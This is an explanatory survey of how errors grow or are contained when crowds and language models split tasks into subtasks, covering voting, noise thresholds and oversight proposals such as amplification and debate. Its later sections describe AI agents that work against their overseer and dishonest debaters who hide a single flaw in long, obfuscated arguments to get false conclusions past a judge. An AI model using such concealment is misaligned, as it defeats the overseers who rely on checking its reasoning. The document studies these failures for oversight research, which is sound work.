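# How errors compound when crowds and models split complex tasks into subtasks

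## What a decomposition tree is and where errors enter it

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their results into an answer to the whole. Factories and newsrooms have long worked this way, but their workers know roughly what they are making together. Researchers who study crowds and language models have split tasks much further, so that a worker may read one page of a long file, or a model may receive one chunk of text and a line of instructions, without seeing the rest. Other workers then build on any mistakes made in these subtasks. The reliability of the final answer depends on whether those mistakes shrink or grow as the results are combined.

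### One task, split twice

Suppose an editor has fifteen intelligence documents and needs a short report on where a group of terrorists is going to set off a bomb. This example comes from an experiment in *Dropping the Baton* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019), which gave online workers fictional documents based on a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Ten documents held evidence mixed with noise, and the other five described similar plots only to mislead. The right answer was the New York Stock Exchange. Li and colleagues arranged the work as five steps in a row, but the same material fits a tree.

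The editor makes three batches of five documents and asks what each batch reveals about the target. Whoever receives a batch splits it again and gives each document to a separate worker. The result is a decomposition tree. Its root is the whole task, and its leaves are the fifteen single documents, which nobody divides further. The tree's depth is the number of splits between the root and the furthest leaf, which here is two. Someone then has to combine each batch's five sets of notes into a summary, and the editor has to combine the three summaries into the report. These four steps are called merges. The four splits, fifteen readings and four merges make 23 pieces of work, not counting any checking.

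A context slice is the part of the total information that one worker sees, such as one document for a reader or five sets of notes for the person who summarises a batch. A microtask is a subtask small enough for a crowd worker to do in seconds or minutes, usually without knowing what it is for.

### Five places where an error can enter

Errors can start with a bad split. In the bomb plot, anonymous phone calls matter, and the names of the phones' owners are in other documents. If the editor tells every reader to list only possible targets, no one records who owns which phone. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM*. The task is to find the second smallest number in a long list, and the obvious split asks each worker for the second smallest number in one part of it. If the parts are 1, 5, 9 and 2, 6, 7, the workers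 correctly return 5 and 6, but the answer to the whole task is 2, which neither worker returned. The split only works if each worker returns the two smallest numbers in its part.

The most familiar error is a wrong leaf, where the worker has everything needed and still makes a mistake. One of Li and colleagues' workers rejected a relevant document on the grounds that its dates fell after the attack, but they fell before it. The per-step error rate is the probability that a step goes wrong even though its input is right.

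Errors caused by lost context can look like carelessness, but more care would not have prevented them. Two of the fifteen documents mentioned the terrorists only by aliases, and workers needed a different document to know that the names were aliases. The crowd left both documents out. Three workers had rated each document, and the majority decided. Majority voting can correct one careless reader's mistake, but it does not remove correlated errors, which several workers make together, as when they all lack the same document.

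Even when the pieces are good, merging them badly can ruin the result. Late in Li and colleagues' pipeline, workers used profiles that collected the earlier findings to judge candidate locations. One worker dismissed the stock exchange, the correct target, on the grounds that few of the findings referred to it directly. Counting mentions in this way, the worker missed how the place connected to the plot. An editor who picks the place that most summaries name would make the same mistake.

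Finally, a check can miss an error. Li and colleagues asked a second worker to review each set of extracted facts and add whatever was missing. Even after this review, the facts included a cigarette that someone had tossed into a waste basket in a carpet shop, but not the resulting fire, which led firemen to several cartons of C-4 explosive, or the fact that the shop belonged to one of the terrorists. Omissions seem to be especially hard to catch. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by the research nonprofit Ought (2020), people judging single steps of an argument often overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

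The borders between these kinds are not sharp. One could call the alias problem a bad split, since an editor who had put the alias document into every context slice would have prevented it. But the distinction matters for the remedy. A better reader cures a wrong leaf and does nothing for a reader who never received the page. Xu and colleagues make this exact for a system that cuts up a text, processes the parts and merges the results. They measure what share of the ideal score the system keeps and write that share as a product of three ratios:

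- *Task fidelity*: the score of the best possible merge of perfect partial results, divided by the ideal score.
- *Aggregator fidelity*: the score of the actual merge, given perfect partial results, divided by the score of the best possible merge of the same results.
- *Model fidelity*: the score of the actual merge, given the workers' actual results, divided by its score given perfect ones.

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the middle terms, so the equation always holds. The first ratio reflects errors from both bad splits and lost context, and better workers cannot raise it. The second reflects only errors in the merge, and the third reflects only errors in the leaves. The equation has no separate term for checking, which limits its usefulness for systems that rely on review.

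Li and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen to an error once it has entered the tree. An inherited error passes on unchanged, as when the information in the two discarded alias documents was missing from everything that later workers produced. A compounding error is a new mistake that a worker makes because the input was already wrong, as when garbled notes confuse the next reader about what the task is. In what they call an accidental cure, a later worker removes an earlier error without looking for it. Some irrelevant material in the bomb plot dropped out this way because later workers could not connect it to any known fact.

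### Three lines of research

The oldest relevant literature is about paid crowds. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters post small jobs and strangers do them for small sums. These workers rarely stay long, so a large job has to be split into small pieces. Bernstein (2012), in *Crowd-Powered Systems*, gave a second reason for splitting. Crowd work is error-prone, so he broke complex tasks into simpler steps that others could verify. Splitting was meant to reduce error, though the example above, with its 23 pieces of work, casts some doubt on that. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier crowd systems gave workers clean input that researchers had prepared, or had experts step in along the way. Good results under those conditions are weak evidence of how errors spread when one stranger's output goes straight to the next.

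Factored cognition, which Ought took up as a research project in 2018, starts from a thought experiment. Ought's *Factored Cognition* begins with the questions one person could answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. It then gives that person 100 assistants, equally able and also limited to fifteen minutes each, who work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each assistant gets 100 assistants too, which adds 10,000 people at the second level. Which questions would stay out of reach? Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving math problems by relay*, test the hypothesis that people can solve complex cognitive tasks through "recursive decomposition into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks" that are easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if a worker can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. If the root is a hard physics problem, someone at a leaf need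 not know that physics is involved. Members of ordinary teams, by contrast, usually know what they are trying to solve.

Goldhaber and Evans call their wording of the hypothesis loose, and it leaves open the possibility that a good way to split a problem exists but people who each see only one node can't find it. The hypothesis is useful in practice only if they can, since otherwise they split the problem badly.

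Language models have since taken over the workers' role. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, a planner model decides how to split a long text and writes the instructions, worker models each process one chunk, and a manager model merges the results. They split the text partly to improve accuracy, because models tend to do worse as their input grows. Ought has a different reason for splitting tasks. Its tutorial on programming with language models, also called *Factored Cognition*, treats splitting as a precondition for building systems from steps that people understand and can supervise directly, as opposed to systems trained only on final results. Xu and colleagues used the same model for every worker and for the manager. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so correlated errors are a more pressing worry here than in a crowd of people.

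### Why the question matters for AI oversight

A person can't train an AI system by judging its work if the work is too hard for them to judge. Two proposals from 2018 try to get past this limit by building the supervision of a hard task out of the supervision of easier ones. In this general approach, called recursive oversight, people supervise a system with help from other systems, and either supervise those helpers in turn or split their work into parts small enough to check. If errors grow inside such a structure, the overseer approves bad work without realizing it.

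Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A human expert breaks a question into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current AI agent, and composes an answer from the replies. The agent then trains to predict the answers that the human and the copies would produce together. At first its replies are random and the human does everything alone. Once the agent learns to answer the simplest questions, the human can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the agent learns next. In the ideal case, the agent ends up approximating an exponentially large team of humans, even though each round of training splits a question only once.

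Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The human asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what risks each carries. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and so on, and construction splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how the proposed project differs from them. They stress that the split need not be efficient, because an agent can learn from ten cooperating agents even if they do only 10% better than one.

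That requirement is modest for any single round, but over many rounds the answers at one depth are used to produce the answers at the next. Their own tests showed a small effect from this. On a task with repeated shuffles, the team at each depth was slightly less accurate than the agent had been one depth below, since it needed several correct answers from the agent to produce one of its own. But these were toy problems in which a hand-written algorithm supplied the splits and the lowest-level questions always received correct answers, so errors had little chance to enter at two of the five points. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

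Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start from a different training method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well on it. In recursive reward modelling, when the behaviour becomes too complex for the user to assess, agents trained the same way on simpler tasks help with the assessment. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, so the user does not have to read every draft in full. The method relies on the assumption that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it.

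A bad split is especially damaging here because the new agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction, so the user has to divide the evaluation exhaustively. If no helper looks at whether the plot is original, training gives the agent no incentive to make it original. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division and another could criticise it for omissions, which shifts the difficulty to checking the division. They also name "whether errors accumulate" as an important open question. Small mistakes in a helper might cause larger ones in the agent it helps to train, or a well-designed process might dampen them. If the accumulated error is bounded and each level of training works, they think one could argue for the whole hierarchy step by step, as in a proof by induction.

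### Slow decline, collapse, and two ways to be large

Under graceful degradation, the final error rate levels off or rises slowly as a tree gets deeper. Under catastrophic degradation, accuracy falls towards zero or towards chance, depending on the task. Even a useless tree gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, but it has almost no chance of getting a long calculation right if every part must be correct.

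"Deeper" can mean having more levels or having a longer chain, however. A tree's depth is its number of levels. A chain is a series of subtasks in which each takes the previous result as its input, and its length is the number of steps. The two differ in the shuffling task of Christiano and colleagues, which asks where an item ends up after 32 repetitions of the same shuffle. One can follow the item shuffle by shuffle, in a chain of length 32. One can also ask where it is after 16 shuffles and where it goes in the next 16, then keep halving until, after five splits, each question is about a single shuffle. This tree has depth five, but it still has 32 leaves, and each still needs the result of the one before. A tree can also be wide and shallow with hardly any chain, as with the fifteen readers, who never wait for each other.

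Much of the evidence concerns length only. Goldhaber and Evans ran a relay in which each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to the next, and they contrast this with Ought's later tree-shaped experiments. EleutherAI, a research group that works on language models, tested models on nested arithmetic such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)). Although the brackets are nested, a model works through them from the inside out, one operation after another, without any branching. Li and colleagues' pipeline is a mixture, with five steps in sequence and the work in most steps spread over many workers. The longest chain in the relay had 41 players, while the trees in Ought's experiment with arguments went no deeper than two levels.

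## What probability theory says about depth, noise and redundancy

Suppose that every node in a decomposition tree, meaning every piece of work, has to be right for the final answer to be right, and that nodes fail independently. If each of the n nodes succeeds with probability p, the whole tree succeeds with probability pⁿ. The number of nodes grows quickly with depth. With three branches per split, there are 13 nodes at depth 2, 121 at depth 4 and 1,093 at depth 6. If each node is 99% reliable, the final answer is right about 88% of the time at depth 2, 30% at depth 4 and 0.002% at depth 6. For 90% success at depth 6, each node could fail only about once in 10,000 tries.

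This is catastrophic degradation, but the formula is pessimistic in two ways. First, it ignores clustering. If one confused editor causes fifty bad nodes in one run and none in the next, more runs are free of errors. If all nodes failed together or not at all, the tree would be right 99% of the time. Second, the formula treats every error as fatal, although some may be corrected by accident.

*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956) analyzes a case where errors can cancel. A memory unit holds a yes or a no and passes it on to itself in each cycle, flipping it by mistake with probability e. A second flip undoes the first, so a unit that starts out right is still right after s cycles with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ˢ. With a 1% error rate and 100 cycles, this probability is 57%, while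 the chance that no cycle went wrong is only 37%. Cancelling does not help much, though, because the probability of being right still falls towards ½ as the cycles add up. Von Neumann called this state irrelevance because the output no longer depends on the input. When the answer is a number or a paragraph, errors seldom cancel at all, since a second mistake will rarely restore the right answer.

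### Taking a vote at every level

Von Neumann's remedy was to do the same work several times and trust the majority. Suppose a node receives three independent results that ought to be identical, each wrong with probability x. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, with probability 3x²(1 − x), or if all three are, with probability x³. Together that makes 3x² − 2x³. The node itself then flips its output with probability e, so the new error rate is

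e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

The next level takes this as its x, and so on up the tree. To see where this leads, it helps to track how much better than a coin toss the results are. Write x = ½ − d, where d is the edge over a coin toss. Substituting this into the formula gives a new edge of

(1 − 2e)(3d/2 − 2d³).

When d is small, the d³ term hardly matters. The vote multiplies the edge by 3/2, and the node's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2e. A small edge therefore grows only if 3/2 × (1 − 2e) is greater than 1, so e must be below 1/6. If e is 1/6 or higher, every level shrinks the edge, and the tree's output approaches a coin flip as levels are added. If e is below 1/6, the error rate settles where the two effects balance, at ½ − ½√((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)).

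For e = 0.05 this is 5.9%, at any depth. The quality of the leaves stops mattering after a few levels, provided they are better than a coin toss. The table compares two trees, one with reliable nodes and poor leaves and the other with noisy nodes and better leaves.

| Levels of voting | Error rate with e = 0.05, leaves wrong 30% of the time | Error rate with e = 0.2, leaves wrong 20% of the time |
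|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | 30% |
| 4 | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 6% | 39% |
| No limit | 5.9% | 50% |

The collapse at e = 0.2 is slow, so researchers who test only two levels could easily mistake it for a mild decline. The error rate can also be high below the threshold. At e = 0.15, it levels off at 31%. It can never settle below e because, as von Neumann pointed out, a single last component produces the output and nothing after it corrects its mistakes.

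### What redundancy costs

Voting needs results that should agree, and most merges in a decomposition tree don't have them. The editor in the bomb plot combines three summaries of different batches, so no summary can outvote another. For merges like this, von Neumann could only show that the error rate is at most e + 3x, a bound that grows with every level. He therefore alternated these merges with votes. Three separate copies of everything below a node produce its inputs, a majority vote settles each input, and the node then combines them. His proof for this arrangement needs e to be below 0.73%, much lower than 1/6. For a final error rate of 2%, each component may fail at most 0.41% of the time.

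The copies multiply at every level, since each copy needs three copies of its own inputs. In the three-branch tree, doing every subtask three times turns 1,093 pieces of work at depth 6 into almost 598,000. For a calculation with 160 consecutive steps, von Neumann estimated that the number of components would exceed the number of electrons in the universe, and he called the procedure impractical. His second design, multiplexing, replaced each line with a bundle of lines, about 20,000 in the cases that interested him. The state of the great majority of lines determined the state of the bundle. With this design, the result no longer depends on a single last component, and the number of components no longer triples with each step.

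Von Neumann did not assume that votes could be counted without error, but people who split tasks today can have a computer do this. Several workers can do the same step from the same agreed input, and only the winning result passes to the next step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) contains a theorem for such chains. If the right result is more likely than each wrong one by a fixed margin, the number of samples needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. MAKER, a system of language models, used this kind of voting in a run of a million steps.

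Majority voting also makes the tree of 1,093 nodes more reliable. With one worker per node and a 1% error rate, the whole tree succeeds 0.002% of the time. With three independent workers at every node, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the tree succeeds 72% of the time. With five, it succeeds about 99% of the time, but needs roughly 5,500 pieces of work, five times as many as with one. These gains require that the workers err independently and that the computer can tell when two results are the same.

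### How much noise any tree can bear

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no way of combining three inputs can cope with noisier nodes. A formula is a network of gates, each of which takes yes-or-no inputs and sends a yes-or-no output to only one other gate. A decomposition tree has this shape if each result is used only once. If every gate has three inputs and flips its output with probability 1/6 or more, the error rate of any formula approaches one half as the function it computes takes more inputs.

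If a formula has enough inputs, at least one must enter far below the root. The proof fixes all the other inputs so that the answer depends on this one. The formula then has to carry one bit through many noisy gates. Hajek and Weller show that, at this level of noise, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority vote, and even a majority vote loses it. Similarly, the document that explains the terrorists' aliases has to survive every merge between its leaf and the final report.

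If gates fail with a probability below 1/6, every function has a formula whose error rate stays below one half by a fixed amount. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) stresses that this is a weak kind of reliability. The result also requires gates that fail with exactly the stated probability, which Hajek and Weller call "reliably unreliable". If a designer knows only an upper limit on the error rate, Hajek and Weller could prove that reliable computation is possible only for limits up to about 8.4%. Nobody knows the exact error rates of crowd workers or language models, so 8.4% is the safer analogy.

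More inputs per gate raise the limit. Evans and Schulman found the exact threshold for any odd number of inputs, and their formula gives 23% for five and 27% for seven. A majority of five can make up for more noise than a majority of three because it multiplies a small edge by 1.875 instead of 1.5. Restricting the kind of gate lowers the limit. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper also called *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a threshold of about 8.9% for formulas built only from two-input gates that output no when both inputs are yes, and yes otherwise.

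*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) presents a different argument, which also covers networks that reuse results. A gate that flips its output with probability e passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information it would otherwise carry about an original input. Each level therefore loses information, but it can also multiply the number of paths from the input to the output by up to k, where k is the number of inputs per gate. Reliable computation requires k(1 − 2e)² > 1, so that the extra paths can outweigh the loss.

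The same inequality yields a minimum depth. With three inputs per gate and 10% noise, a reliable network for a function of very many inputs must be at least about 1.7 times as deep as a noiseless one could be. Extra levels correct errors, so a deeper tree is not necessarily worse. It is unclear how many extra levels are necessary. Hajek and Weller report that, at an error rate of one in a thousand, von Neumann's method uses about 31% of all levels for correction, while the proven minimum for some functions is 0.2%.

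### When one failed check rejects everything

Majority voting treats a false yes and a false no alike, but many systems of checks do not. Suppose an overseer gives each step of an argument to a different judge and rejects the whole argument if any judge objects. If each judge wrongly objects to a sound step with probability a, a valid argument of n steps passes with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. When a is 5% and n is 20, the overseer rejects 64% of valid arguments.

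Three judges per step and a majority rule would cut the false alarms to 0.7% per step and let 86% of valid arguments through. But if an argument has a flaw that is hard to see, such as missing evidence, and each judge overlooks it 60% of the time, the majority overlooks it 65% of the time. Voting makes the more common judgment more likely to win, so it makes a check less accurate when each judge is wrong more than half the time.

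Errors do less harm when there are several routes to an answer and one is enough. A detective who can identify a suspect from either a phone number or a photograph can still succeed if one of them fails. If three independent routes each fail 20% of the time, all three fail only 0.8% of the time. But somebody has to recognise which route succeeded. If a failed route produces a plausible wrong answer instead of no answer, each extra route also adds a chance of accepting something false.

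The usefulness of a check depends on the ratio between how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds that an accepted answer is right. If the odds start even, passing one such check raises them to 3 to 1, and passing a second, independent one raises them to 9 to 1. *Odds Law* (2026) uses this ratio to prove a counterpart of von Neumann's result, with the ratio in place of component quality. A check that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of 1, so repeating it doesn't change the odds.

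### Reliability amplification

In 2016, two years before the paper on iterated amplification, Paul Christiano applied this line of thought to AI oversight under the name "reliability amplification". He worried that a stronger agent built from many decisions by a weaker one would be less reliable than the weaker one. If the stronger agent relies on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the result, it fails about 10% of the time. After several such rounds, failure could become nearly certain even if it was extremely rare at the start.

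Christiano proposed drawing three agents from the same source, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. Each agent then approves or rejects each proposal, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. He was concerned with agents that work against their overseer, rather than with ordinary slips. If each draw produces such an agent with a small probability f, the probability of drawing at least two, enough to win the vote, is about 3f². In the best case, where two good agents always outvote a bad one, f must again start below a threshold to stay low over repeated rounds. Suppose each round builds a stronger agent, which multiplies f by ten, and then holds a vote. An initial 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the process can go on indefinitely. An initial 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%, which is worse than before. The break-even point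 is about 0.34%.

Christiano thought the real problem was considerably harder than redundant computation, mainly because there may be no single right answer for the good agents to agree on. Suppose there are 99 good actions and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents who picked good actions can't recognise each other's choices as good, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. Three good summaries of one document present the same difficulty, because they will differ in nearly every sentence.

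A series of decisions is harder to handle, because an agent's first move may make sense only as part of a plan that the other two don't know. Choosing that move commits the group to one agent, and the others can't take over if that agent fails later. Christiano therefore wanted the agents to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. He also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer bad agent could steer the discussion towards failures that the others don't foresee. Arguing also takes time away from the task. He thought it plausible, but not certain, that the gains in reliability would outpace these losses.

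### A crowd workflow on a budget

A similar problem arises in crowdsourcing, where each extra vote costs a few cents. Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues (2014) analysed Find-Fix-Verify in *BudgetFix*. Bernstein and others developed this method of correcting text for Soylent, a word processor that uses crowd workers. One group of workers marks where a sentence has a mistake, another suggests corrections, and a third votes on them. Each marked position can get several corrections, and each correction needs several votes, so the number of jobs can multiply from phase to phase. The BudgetFix algorithm sets the number of workers for each phase and drops weak candidates early.

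Tran-Thanh and colleagues assume that each sentence contains exactly one mistake and that workers honestly do their best. In the Find phase, the true position of the mistake has to be the most common answer. More than half of the workers must judge correctly whether a position needs correcting in the Fix phase, and more than half must judge a correction correctly in the Verify phase. Tran-Thanh and colleagues then bound the probability of a wrong final result by adding up one term for each phase. The sum is a valid bound even if failures in different phases are related, because the chance that at least one phase fails is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. Each term falls exponentially as its phase gets more workers, so the bound falls exponentially with the budget.

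At realistic budgets, BudgetFix's guarantee can be too weak to rule anything out. In one setting, ten workers look for the mistake, and a candidate goes forward if its share of the answers is within 0.1 of the leader's. The first term of the bound is then 2·exp(−10 × 0.1²/2), or about 1.9, which is already above the maximum probability of 1. The evidence that the method works comes instead from an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 97 sentences. Soylent's rules corrected 89% of them at $1.40 per sentence, and BudgetFix in this setting was equally accurate at $1.08. Of the 163 settings tested, 124 had an accuracy statistically similar to Soylent's and cost 32% less on average. The other 39 were significantly less accurate because they left too few workers to find or fix the mistake.

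BudgetFix never returns to an earlier phase. If the Find workers miss the true position of an error, later workers inherit the mistake and can at best leave correct text unchanged. In a follow-up with 100 sentences, *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows under Budget Constraints*, Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues compared both methods with a new algorithm that spends more on sentences that seem difficult. All three corrected about 85% of the sentences, although small changes to BudgetFix's settings could lower its result to 73%. Bigger budgets helped the new algorithm only up to a point, because there were several sentences that no worker had corrected.

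### Errors that voters share

Shared errors can quickly become the main problem. Suppose three readers each get a document's meaning wrong 10% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose that in 4% of cases the document is misleading and all three misread it, and that in the remaining cases each errs independently with probability 6.25%. Each reader is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time. With a hundred readers the error rate would be very close to 4%, and adding more can't bring it below that. Votes further up the tree don't help either if everything they compare comes from the same misleading document.

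Researchers often express this as an effective number of votes. If N voters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts by a model at a competition problem, which count as only 2.6 votes when ρ is 0.3. Even infinitely many attempts would count as 3.3. Telling each copy of the model to use a different strategy, an obvious remedy, failed in that work.

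It is less clear how strongly errors are correlated among copies of one model. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes the copies as a maximally correlated group, which would make voting among them pointless. But *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from voting among samples of one model, and infers that the errors were close to independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these claims. Repeated samples can be independent on each question and still look correlated across questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

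Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on 70% of questions. On the rest, it has only a 30% chance and usually gives the same wrong answer. A single sample is right 65% of the time, and the accuracy of a vote approaches 70% as the number of samples grows. Voting can help more when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes.

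Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore not make voting more effective. Shared errors also make checking less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

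*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote among 15 models reached 84% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Correlation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a majority vote also counts weak models' answers as much as strong ones'. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as a sign that the group knows the answers. That seems too generous, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right almost 99% of the time.

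Von Neumann knew that independence was the weak point. Multiplexing works only if the lines in each bundle are randomly shuffled between votes, since otherwise copies of the same signal would vote together. He also called it unrealistic to give every component a constant error rate regardless of its inputs and history. That assumption matters for decomposition trees because it leaves out compounding errors. In the recursion, a node is no more likely to err when its inputs are wrong. If bad input raises e, a tree that seemed safely under the threshold may not be.

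Voting cannot correct a wrong split. With the bad split of the second-smallest-number task, even a thousand careful workers per part would all return the same useless number. Redundancy helps only if several editors each split the whole task in their own way and compare their final answers, and only if they make different mistakes in splitting it.

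## What theory says when an error is hidden on purpose

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents. A careless worker who gets 5% of steps wrong makes about five mistakes in a 100-step argument, and a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one. Someone who wants a false conclusion to pass needs only one false step, which ten random checks have a 10% chance of finding. They can also choose where to put it. People in Ought's experiment with arguments often overlooked missing evidence, so leaving evidence out would be a good way to deceive them.

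This matters for AI oversight because the system being checked may also be the one that splits the task into subtasks. In the proposals below, it is, and a second system tries to expose its errors.

### One path through a huge tree

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

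One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16. Suppose one agent, Alice, says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. She says four for 0 to 7, which is right, and three for 8 to 15, where there are only two. The other agent, Bob, picks the second half, and Alice has to split that too. After four rounds she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't.

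Each round halves the range, so a lie about the first trillion numbers takes only 40 rounds to expose. The full decomposition tree has a trillion leaves, but the debate follows a single path from the root to one of them. The judge adds up pairs of numbers along the way and checks one number at the end. More generally, Irving and colleagues showed that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

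The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In a protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob names a result that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's choice, that result and its two inputs, which come to about 23 bits for a calculation with a million operations.

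Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To expose a lie about the first trillion numbers, Bob has to know in every round which half of the remaining numbers contains it.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

A team at OpenAI tried debate with people in the second half of 2019. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, they wanted rules that would let evaluators get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators didn't know. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. Online workers made poor judges at first, so the team began requiring judges to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would still be hard for them.

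Dishonest debaters evaded questions and made vague statements whose meaning they could settle later. In response, the team required debaters to state separate claims and pursue one of them in each round. When a debater questioned what an earlier statement meant, a teammate of the person who made it answered after seeing only the debate up to that statement. This made it harder to change the meaning afterwards.

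In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a remaining problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, including puzzles about an iceberg and a ball on a string. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors.

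Arguments that hide an error are easy to construct in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if it isn't. Bob knows that exactly one of the claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can split both claims again in the same way with new statements. After seven levels, there are 128 leaves and exactly one is false. Each extra level halves the chance that any given leaf is the false one.

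In another example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding any. If Alice says that it has no factors in the lower part of the possible range and none in the upper part, Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To know which, he would have to find a factor, and some encryption is secure only because this is so hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust such arguments, but they found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

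Suppose an argument has 100 steps that all have to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say only that each step is 99% likely to be true. If he picks one at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one hidden flaw. After ten steps check out, the probability of a flaw has only fallen from 50% to 47%, and after fifty it is still 33%. Even a judge who never makes a mistake has to check 89 of the 100 steps to get it below 10%.

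Having debaters state probabilities helps less than one might expect. If Alice is certain of every step and Bob says 99%, Alice looks more accurate in 99 debates out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore penalized confident mistakes heavily enough to outweigh these small wins, but the penalty still comes in only one debate out of 100.

The judge can't reject the argument just because Bob says it has a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say this about a sound argument. Honest arguments about the physics puzzles also became long and depended on many steps. Two had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or so robust that a false conclusion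 would take many flaws. Iterated amplification has an equivalent weakness, since a split can include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer.

One solution, presented in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is to make Alice write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so that Bob can go through them and point to a wrong one. In the paper's protocols, the honest side can win in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many. Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of debate, which was that nobody had to expand the whole tree. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an argument that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when an AI system can follow a short version of it.

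### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve Bob of the task of finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. After correcting an error in the main theorem of their first version, they describe the protocol as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
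2. Alice says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
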